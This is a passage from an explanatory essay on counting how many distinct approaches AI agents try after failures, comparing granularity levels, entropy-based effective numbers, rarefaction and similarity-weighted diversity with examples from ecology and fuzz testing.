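People also go back to earlier work for good reasons. In Yan and colleagues' data, about 9% of versions by the people with the highest final ranks returned to an approach they had left, and 78% of these returns ended with a better score than the version they went back to. Codex made one such return in 658 versions, and MLEvolve made none in 344. Both agents also reran unchanged code to verify a result far less often than people did. Returning to an old approach doesn't add a route, but it may be the best next attempt if the agent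 has learned something since.

### What could the agent have known?

Before an agent can tell which assumption failed, a variant of the failed attempt may be a reasonable test, as A's longer timeout was.

In Qi and colleagues' system, an early step counts as a definite error only if the agent commits to something wrong when the evidence against it is already visible. If that evidence appears later, the system marks the error as starting at the first step where the agent persists despite it. If the agent never persists, the system treats the early step as exploration.

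Singh and colleagues apply their retry label to any repeat or superficial variant that keeps the failed assumption, even if the agent made it to find out what was wrong. Some of the retries in their table may therefore have been sensible tests.

Agent A's attempts 2 to 5 show how an agent can run out of reasons to retry. Suppose that the first curl command timed out and that there were four plausible explanations, with invented probabilities: a brief fault (40%), a slow host (20%), a problem with curl (5%) and an offline host (35%). Suppose also that each attempt succeeds if and only if the explanation it tests is correct. Each failure then rules out one explanation and makes the others proportionally more likely. For example, once the second attempt has ruled out a brief fault, the chance of a slow host rises from 20% to 20/60, or 33%.

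| Attempt | Explanation it tests | Chance of success beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 2. The same curl command | a brief fault | 40% |
| 3. curl with a longer timeout | a slow host | 33% |
| 4. wget from the host | a problem with curl | 12.5% |
| 5. A Python download from the host | none that remains | 0% |

With these assumptions, the exact repeat was the most promising of the four attempts, and the one that looks most original had no chance of working. The second and third attempts were reasonable. The fourth was defensible because it took only a few seconds, but A could have learned more by using curl to contact another site. If that had worked, A would have known that curl and the network were fine and that the problem was probably with the host. The fifth attempt tested only what A had already ruled out.

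The error message could change this assessment. "Connection refused" usually means a machine answered but no program was accepting connections, so a longer timeout would be pointless. If the error was that the host's name could not be found, wget and Python would probably fail for the same reason as curl, and A should have checked the address or tried a mirror.

With this approach, a judge can excuse almost any variant by inventing an explanation for it to test, such as that the host accepts requests from Python but blocks curl and wget. To limit this, the rubric can require the judge to name the explanation that an attempt tests and quote the part of the log that left it open. The judge can also check whether the agent used the result. There would be a stronger case for calling A's wget attempt a test if A had said it was trying wget to rule out a problem with curl, and had then moved to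 a mirror when wget failed, but A tried the same host a fifth time.

None of this changes the number of routes if they are distinguished by which server must be up. But what A could have known matters for judging how well it adapted. A researcher can label separately whether an attempt keeps the failed assumption and whether the agent already had enough evidence to reject it.

The second label would also help avoid giving agent B too much credit. B never retried the download, which saved it four useless attempts because the host was offline. But if B saw only a single timeout, it had little evidence that the host was down. If the fault had lasted only a second, repeating the curl command would have fetched the file, and B's disk search and the script it wrote to rebuild the file would have been unnecessary.

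## How does the choice of granularity change the score?

Granularity is how much two attempts must differ to count as different routes. The choice of granularity determines whether agent A or agent B seems to have tried more routes. The table shows the number of groups in each log at four levels, from finest to coarsest.

| Two attempts count as different if | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| they are separate attempts | 9 | 4 |
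| their commands differ | 8 | 4 |
| their assumptions differ, such as which server must be up | 4 | 4 |
| their mechanisms differ | 1 | 4 |

The last row uses four broad mechanisms: transferring the file over the network, finding it locally, rebuilding it and asking for it. All nine of A's attempts are transfers over the network, so they count as one mechanism. If we separated installing a package from downloading a file, A would have two.

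So A leads eight to four if we count distinct commands, the agents tie at four if we count assumptions, and B leads four to one if we count mechanisms. B's count stays at four because its four attempts differ from one another in all three.

### Why the ranking can reverse

The partition in each row refines the one in the row below, and refining a partition never lowers the count. Suppose partition P refines partition Q, so each group of P lies inside exactly one group of Q. Every group of Q contains at least one attempt, and the group of P with that attempt must lie inside it. Every group of Q therefore contains at least one group of P, and no two groups of Q contain the same one, so P has at least as many groups as Q.

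This guarantee applies to each log separately, so it doesn't limit how much one agent's count rises compared with another's. Moving from mechanisms to assumptions adds three routes to A's count and none to B's, and moving to commands adds four more to A's.

A longer log can also reach a higher count, since the number of routes can't exceed the number of attempts. All agents score one at the coarsest level, where every attempt counts as "trying to get the file". At the finest level, each attempt is its own route, so the agent with the longer log always scores higher. If the agent with the shorter log leads at any level, it must therefore lose that lead at some finer one.

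Dividing by the number of attempts does not fully solve this. A then has 0.89 routes per attempt at the command level, 0.44 at the assumption level and 0.11 at the mechanism level, while B has 1 at all three, but an agent that tried once and gave up would also score 1. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they count species, because the number of species rises more slowly than the number of individual animals or plants examined. Colwell and colleagues (2012) warn that simple ratios of species to individuals seriously distort the comparison and that nobody should rely on them.

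Finer granularity can lower a ratio even when the number of routes found doesn't fall. Suppose a reference list contains the four broad mechanisms, and A covers 25% of it and B covers 100%. If the researcher replaces "transfer over the network" with the four servers that A tried, the list has seven routes, and each agent has found four of them. A's coverage rises and B's falls, both to 57%. Routes per attempt can also fall if the finer analysis splits the log into smaller attempts. If B's rebuild became three attempts on one route, B would have four routes in six attempts, or 0.67.

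### The effective number of routes

A plain count gives A one route for its five attempts on the host and one for its single attempt on mirror 1. The effective number of routes gives less weight to routes that the agent seldom used:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of attempts that follow route i. The expression in brackets is the Shannon entropy of the shares, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread.

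At the assumption level, A's shares are 5/9 for the host, 1/9 for mirror 1, 2/9 for mirror 2 and 1/9 for the package server. The entropy is 1.15, so D is 3.16. B used each of its four routes once, so its D is 4. The correction breaks the tie in B's favour, but the ranking still reverses at the command level, where A leads by 7.72 to 4.

The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of routes. Going from four equally common routes to eight raises the entropy by only half, from 1.39 to 2.08, but doubles the effective number. Jost recommends this conversion to ecologists for the same reason in *Entropy and diversity*.

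Fu and colleagues report both cluster counts and effective numbers for their mathematics solutions. The model with standard training had 1.97 effective strategies per problem, and the model with the new training had 2.24. This difference of 0.27 is smaller than the 0.37 difference in cluster counts, so part of the new model's advantage came from clusters with few solutions. Some of these small clusters may be real but rare strategies, and others may result from over-splitting, so 0.27 is probably the more cautious estimate.

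The effective number belongs to a family of measures with a parameter, q. The measure is the plain count of routes at q = 0 and the exponential of the entropy at q = 1. As q grows, rare routes get less weight, and in the limit the measure depends only on the most common route. A scores 4 at q = 0, 3.16 at q = 1, 2.61 at q = 2 and 1.8 in the limit, while B scores 4 at every q.

*Measuring diversity* (Leinster and Cobbold, 2012) recommends plotting the effective number over the whole range of q, because the ranking of two communities often depends on q. On a Caribbean coral reef, surveyors found three fewer species in 2005 than in 1996. But for q of 1 or more, the reef's effective number was two to three species higher in 2005, because the corals were spread more evenly among the remaining species. Among 16 sites on the Norwegian seabed, the ranking changed with q for at least 53 of the 120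 pairs.

A researcher who uses the effective number chooses to count repeating a route against an agent. If A had tried the host ten more times, its effective number would have fallen, even though it would still have used the same four routes. That makes sense when the question is how an agent divides its effort, but not when it is how many routes the agent can find.

The shares also depend on how the researcher weights the attempts. If B's rebuild took 12 steps and its other attempts took one each, weighting by steps would cut B's effective number from 4 to 2.05. If each of A's attempts took a single step, A would stay at 3.16 and score higher than B. Collins and Simberloff (2009) caution that combining the number of species and their abundances into one statistic obscures the importance of each, so it is better to report the plain count of routes alongside the effective number.

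### Comparing equal numbers of attempts

Ecologists often compare samples of different sizes by rarefaction, which estimates how many species would appear in a smaller random sample. The formula is the same as for cov@N, the expected number of approaches among N solutions, but here we also count failed attempts. We add up each route's chance of appearing in the sample. To match B's log, we draw four of A's nine attempts. Only one of the 126 possible draws leaves out the host, so the host contributes 0.99. Mirror 2 contributes 0.72, and mirror 1 and the package server contribute 0.44 each. The total is 2.60 routes.

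The table compares this with the other counts for A. B scores 4 in every cell, so it has no column.

| Level | Plain count | Effective number | Rarefied to four attempts | A's actual first four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 8 | 7.72 | 3.83 | 3 |
| Assumption | 4 | 3.16 | 2.60 | 1 |
| Mechanism | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With equal numbers of attempts, B leads at all three levels. A led on commands because its log was longer. Equalizing the attempts won't always remove a reversal, but it does here because B never repeated a route, and no agent can find more than four routes in four attempts.

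The last two columns differ most at the assumption level. A's first four attempts all depended on the dead host, so they followed one route, not 2.60. Rarefaction assumes that the sample is well mixed, as Colwell and colleagues explain in an earlier paper in *Ecology*. Real species counts rise unevenly because species cluster in space or time. A's routes are also clustered, because it stayed with the dead host for five attempts and then used three other servers in four attempts. Any four consecutive attempts from its log contain between one and three routes.

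Rarefaction also discards the order of the attempts, so it can't show how quickly an agent changed course. Cutting both logs after four attempts keeps the order but gives A no credit for the mirrors or the package.

Both methods also treat the length of a log as unrelated to how the agent's attempts turned out. If B stopped because its user supplied the file, its log is short because it succeeded, and we can't tell how many more routes it would have tried. If B gave up while A went on and got the file from the package, cutting A's log after four attempts removes the attempt that succeeded.

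### Letting routes be partly similar

The levels in the first table force a yes-or-no choice. At the assumption level, a download from mirror 1 is as different from a download from the host as asking the user is. At the mechanism level, the two downloads are the same. Leinster and Cobbold's measure allows answers in between. The researcher assigns every pair of routes a similarity zᵢⱼ from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For q = 1, the diversity is

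D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln sᵢ), where sᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ pⱼ

Here sᵢ is the average similarity between route i and all the attempts in the log. If every pair of different routes has zero similarity, sᵢ equals pᵢ and the formula gives the ordinary effective number.

Suppose that two different routes with the same mechanism have a similarity of ½. For A's host route, s is 5/9 + ½ × 4/9 = 7/9. It is 5/9 for mirror 1 and the package server, and 11/18 for mirror 2. These values give A a diversity of 1.46. B's diversity is still 4 if its four routes have nothing in common.

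The result for A depends heavily on the similarity that the researcher chooses:

| Similarity between A's routes | A's diversity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16 |
| 0.25 | 1.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.46 |
| 0.75 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1 |

The top row is the effective number at the assumption level, and the bottom row is the count at the mechanism level. The researcher now chooses a number between 0 and 1 instead of choosing between the two levels.

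This is still an improvement when the boundaries between routes are doubtful. In one of Leinster and Cobbold's examples, three species make up 10%, 30% and 60% of a community, and biologists then split the largest into two equal species. For q = 1, the effective number rises from 2.45 to 3.72 if the two new species count as completely different, but only to 2.53 if they have a similarity of 0.9. Likewise, if a judge split one route in two, the score would change little as long as the researcher gave the two halves a high similarity.

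Accounting for similarity can also change a ranking. Leinster and Cobbold compared butterflies of one subfamily in the canopy and undergrowth of an Ecuadorian rainforest. When they treated all species as completely different, the canopy was at least as diverse for every q. When they treated species of the same genus as half similar, the undergrowth was more diverse for q above about 1, because 142 of the 196 canopy butterflies belonged to a single genus, compared with 34 of the 82 in the undergrowth. The canopy resembles A's log, which also contains mostly varieties of one thing.

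Leinster and Cobbold admit that the value of one half was arbitrary. They reply that ignoring similarity is also a choice, because it sets every similarity to zero. This is fair, but it doesn't help anyone choose a value for agents. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* applies the measure to places in AI-generated images, but a researcher has different grounds for judging how similar two places are than for judging how similar two ways of getting a file are.

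Giving B's routes zero similarity is also generous, because its disk search and its rebuild both need a readable disk. If those two routes had a similarity of 0.5, B's diversity would fall from 4 to 3.27. B would still be well ahead of A, so the ranking here doesn't depend on assuming zero similarity.

### A precedent from software testing

For most agents' logs, nobody knows the correct number of routes, so it is hard to tell how much a bad choice of granularity distorts a comparison. Software testers had a similar counting problem when comparing fuzzers, which are programs that feed another program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash. Many inputs can trigger the same bug, so researchers have to decide which crashes come from the same bug. In one case, in 2018, they could check the answer.

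In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees and colleagues ran two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, on an old version of cxxfilt, a program that makes compiler-generated names readable. Developers had since fixed most of its bugs. They built 812 versions of the program and ran 57,142 crashing inputs on each. If a fix stopped two inputs from crashing the program, those inputs had triggered the same bug.

| Method | "Unique" crashes or bugs |
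|---|---|
| Coverage profile | 57,044 |
| Stack hash | 595 |
| Fixes by developers | 9 |

The coverage method counts a crash as unique if the program took a step through its code that no earlier crash had taken, or skipped one that all earlier crashes had taken. It overcounted the bugs by a factor of more than 6,000. The stack hash compares only the last few function calls before the crash, in this case three, and overcounted by a factor of about 66.

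Stack hashes also made the opposite error of merging distinct bugs. One bug produced 362 different hashes, but about 16% of all hashes matched more than one bug. Another bug had only two crashing inputs, and both shared hashes with other bugs, so a researcher who relied on hashes could have missed it. Because the method over-merges as well as over-splits, dividing its count by 66 wouldn't correct it.

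The overcount also affected the comparison between the fuzzers. AFLFast found many more "unique" crashes than AFL, with a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰, so a gap that large would almost never occur by chance if the fuzzers were equally good. When Klees and colleagues counted bugs instead, AFLFast was only slightly ahead and the p-value was 0.066, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Runs with more crashes didn't reliably find more bugs, so the overcount distorted the comparison instead of inflating both fuzzers' counts by the same factor.

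The number of function calls in a stack hash sets its granularity, and no number works for every bug. In one example in the paper, comparing three calls correctly identifies one bug, comparing five splits it in two, and comparing two merges it with another bug. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes a coarse hash based on function names and a finer one that adds line numbers and the rest of the stack.

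Even the count of nine bugs involved judgement. Klees and colleagues say that what counts as a distinct bug is subjective, and they split one large change to the program into five fixes by hand. If all five are among the nine, counting that change as one fix would have reduced the total to five. This uncertainty is tiny compared with the gap between 9 and 57,044.

Later researchers applied parts of this lesson. *FuzzerAid* (2022) again used developers' patches as the correct answer to test a new way to group crashes. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) rejected coverage profiles because they overcount, and compared entire stacks instead. On one program it counted 264 bugs for one fuzzer and 8 for another. These counts may still be too high, because comparing more of the stack usually splits crashes into more groups.

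Agents' logs don't come with a history of fixes, but a researcher can sometimes make one, for example by bringing the host back online in a copy of A's environment and rerunning A's attempts. If the first five all worked, they had failed for the same reason, whatever program A had used. This test groups failures by cause, which fits the assumption level, but it doesn't identify mechanisms. If the machine had lost its network connection, restoring it might make all of A's attempts work, but a researcher interested in servers would still want to separate them.

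### Counting only the routes that work

A researcher can also avoid rewarding pointless variety by leaving out failed attempts. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths*, use one measure with failures and one without. They had GPT-5-mini name the main idea in each of k solutions to a mathematics problem and group the solutions whose ideas matched. Their two measures are

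overall diversity = |C|

useful diversity = |C⁺| / number of correct solutions

where C is the set of groups among all the solutions and C⁺ is the set of groups that contain a correct one.

Wu and colleagues compared three ways of getting 64 solutions to each competition problem from a solver model with 1.7 billion parameters. In the first, the solver attempted each problem 64 times independently. In the second, another model, the planner, wrote four different outlines at a time, and the solver followed them. In the third, they also trained the planner, rewarding it when at least one of its four outlines led to a correct answer.

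Planning increased overall diversity, which was highest for the untrained planner. The trained planner had the highest useful diversity, at 15.9%, or about one distinct approach for every six correct solutions. So which planner is more diverse depends on whether failed solutions count. The trained planner also solved the most problems, with 62.2% solved at least once in 64 tries, compared with 57.8% for the untrained planner and 53.3% for independent solutions.

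Useful diversity has the same weakness as routes per attempt, because it also divides by a number that differs between methods. A method with one correct solution scores 100%, while a method with 32 correct solutions in four groups scores 12.5%, even though it found four times as many working approaches. If the trained planner solved some hard problems only once or twice, those problems could have raised its average. But its individual solutions were correct slightly more often, which tends to lower the ratio. Comparing equal numbers of correct solutions, as Fu and colleagues did, would show how much of the planner's lead reflects variety.

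Wu and colleagues point out that overall diversity has a problem too, because a model can raise it with solutions that look different but don't help. In their data, groups of four solutions that used more approaches were somewhat more likely to include a correct answer (rank correlation 0.32). The correlation comes from 16 averaged points, so it could easily be due to chance.

Counting only successes leaves at most one attempt from a single agent's run, because only the last attempt in A's or B's log can have worked. Each agent's useful diversity would be 100% if that attempt worked and undefined if it didn't. The measure makes more sense across many runs, where an agent can succeed by different routes. Failed attempts are the evidence for adaptation after failure, so a researcher needs a separate score for them, much as MUTATE has separate scores for paths found and for the originality of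 attempts.

### Testing whether a ranking holds

The number of distinct routes counted depends on the level of granularity, so a sound comparison shows how much the result changes with that level. Researchers should choose the main level before scoring any agent, also report scores at the next coarser and next finer levels, and test whether the ranking of agents holds at all three.

Fixing the level of granularity means writing down which differences count. *Rewarding the Rare* instructs its judge to separate solutions only when their overall strategies are completely distinct, and to ignore differences in sub-steps or implementation. For agents, the rule should also include borderline examples, such as switching to a second mirror site, and state whether each counts as a new route.

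*When Models Disagree* (2026) shows what can happen without such a rule. Four models sorted 1,260 public comments on a proposed US regulation into themes they chose themselves, under five wordings of the instructions. GPT-5.4 found more themes than Gemini 3.1 Pro with three of the wordings and fewer with the other two. On average, GPT-5.4 found 237 themes and Mistral Medium found 137. When the models were given a list of categories from earlier research, each used 15 or 16. Most of the earlier difference between them had come from how finely each model labeled the comments.

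However, a researcher shouldn't set the level of granularity by fixing the number of groups. *LLM-MemCluster* (2025) lets users set a maximum number of clusters and switches to stricter instructions when the model reaches it. This helps to organise a collection of texts, but if the purpose is to count routes, the maximum partly determines the count.

Even with fixed instructions, a judge may draw boundaries differently depending on what else it is comparing. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tested this by having a model group all the proofs of a problem and then group a subset of them again. The two groupings agreed on whether proofs belonged together for about 88% of pairs. Two agents' attempts at a task should therefore go to the judge together and without the agents' names, so that any change in its boundaries affects both.

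The next step is to choose the neighbouring levels. If the main level for A and B groups attempts by the server or other source they depend on, a sensible finer level also separates them by tool, and a sensible coarser level uses the narrow description of mechanisms.

| Level | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Finer: source and tool | 7 | 4 |
| Main: source | 4 | 4 |
| Coarser: mechanism, with packages separate from downloads | 2 | 4 |

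The ranking of the two agents depends on the level of granularity, so the researcher should name the level when reporting which agent found more routes. Comparing the levels also shows that A varied its tools and servers, while B varied the principle.

The neighbouring levels should be ones that someone could defend for the purpose at hand. At the finest level the agent with the longer log wins, and at the coarsest all agents tie, so a researcher who required agreement at every possible level could never rank two agents whose logs differ in length. Choosing the neighbouring levels before seeing the scores also prevents a researcher from stopping just short of the level at which a preferred agent loses.

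Only some conclusions hold across a wide range of granularity levels. In *Coverage, Not Averages*, Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026) tested search engines on groups of related medical topics. They repeated the analysis with five settings, which produced between 155 and 669 groups. Search quality varied about as much within groups at every setting, but the gap between the best and worst groups grew from 0.20 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. A claim about how bad the worst group is would therefore depend on the setting, probably in part because small groups have noisier averages.

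One pair of logs can't support a general ranking of agents, so the last step needs many tasks. At each level, the researcher can subtract one agent's count from the other's on every task, average the differences, and resample the tasks to get a confidence interval. If the interval lies on the same side of zero at all three levels, the ranking holds. If it includes zero at one level, the evidence is weaker there, as it was for AFLFast when Klees and colleagues counted bugs. If it switches sides between levels, the agents differ in what they vary, which can't be seen from a single score.

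Changing the level of granularity is one way to check a score, and changing the embedding model or the judge are others. Fu and colleagues fixed their threshold in advance and repeated the comparison with a second embedding model, but they don't report trying a stricter or looser threshold. When Lee and colleagues had a different judge decide whether the same written plans were distinct, the decisions changed only marginally. Even a small change could matter, though, when two agents' counts are close.
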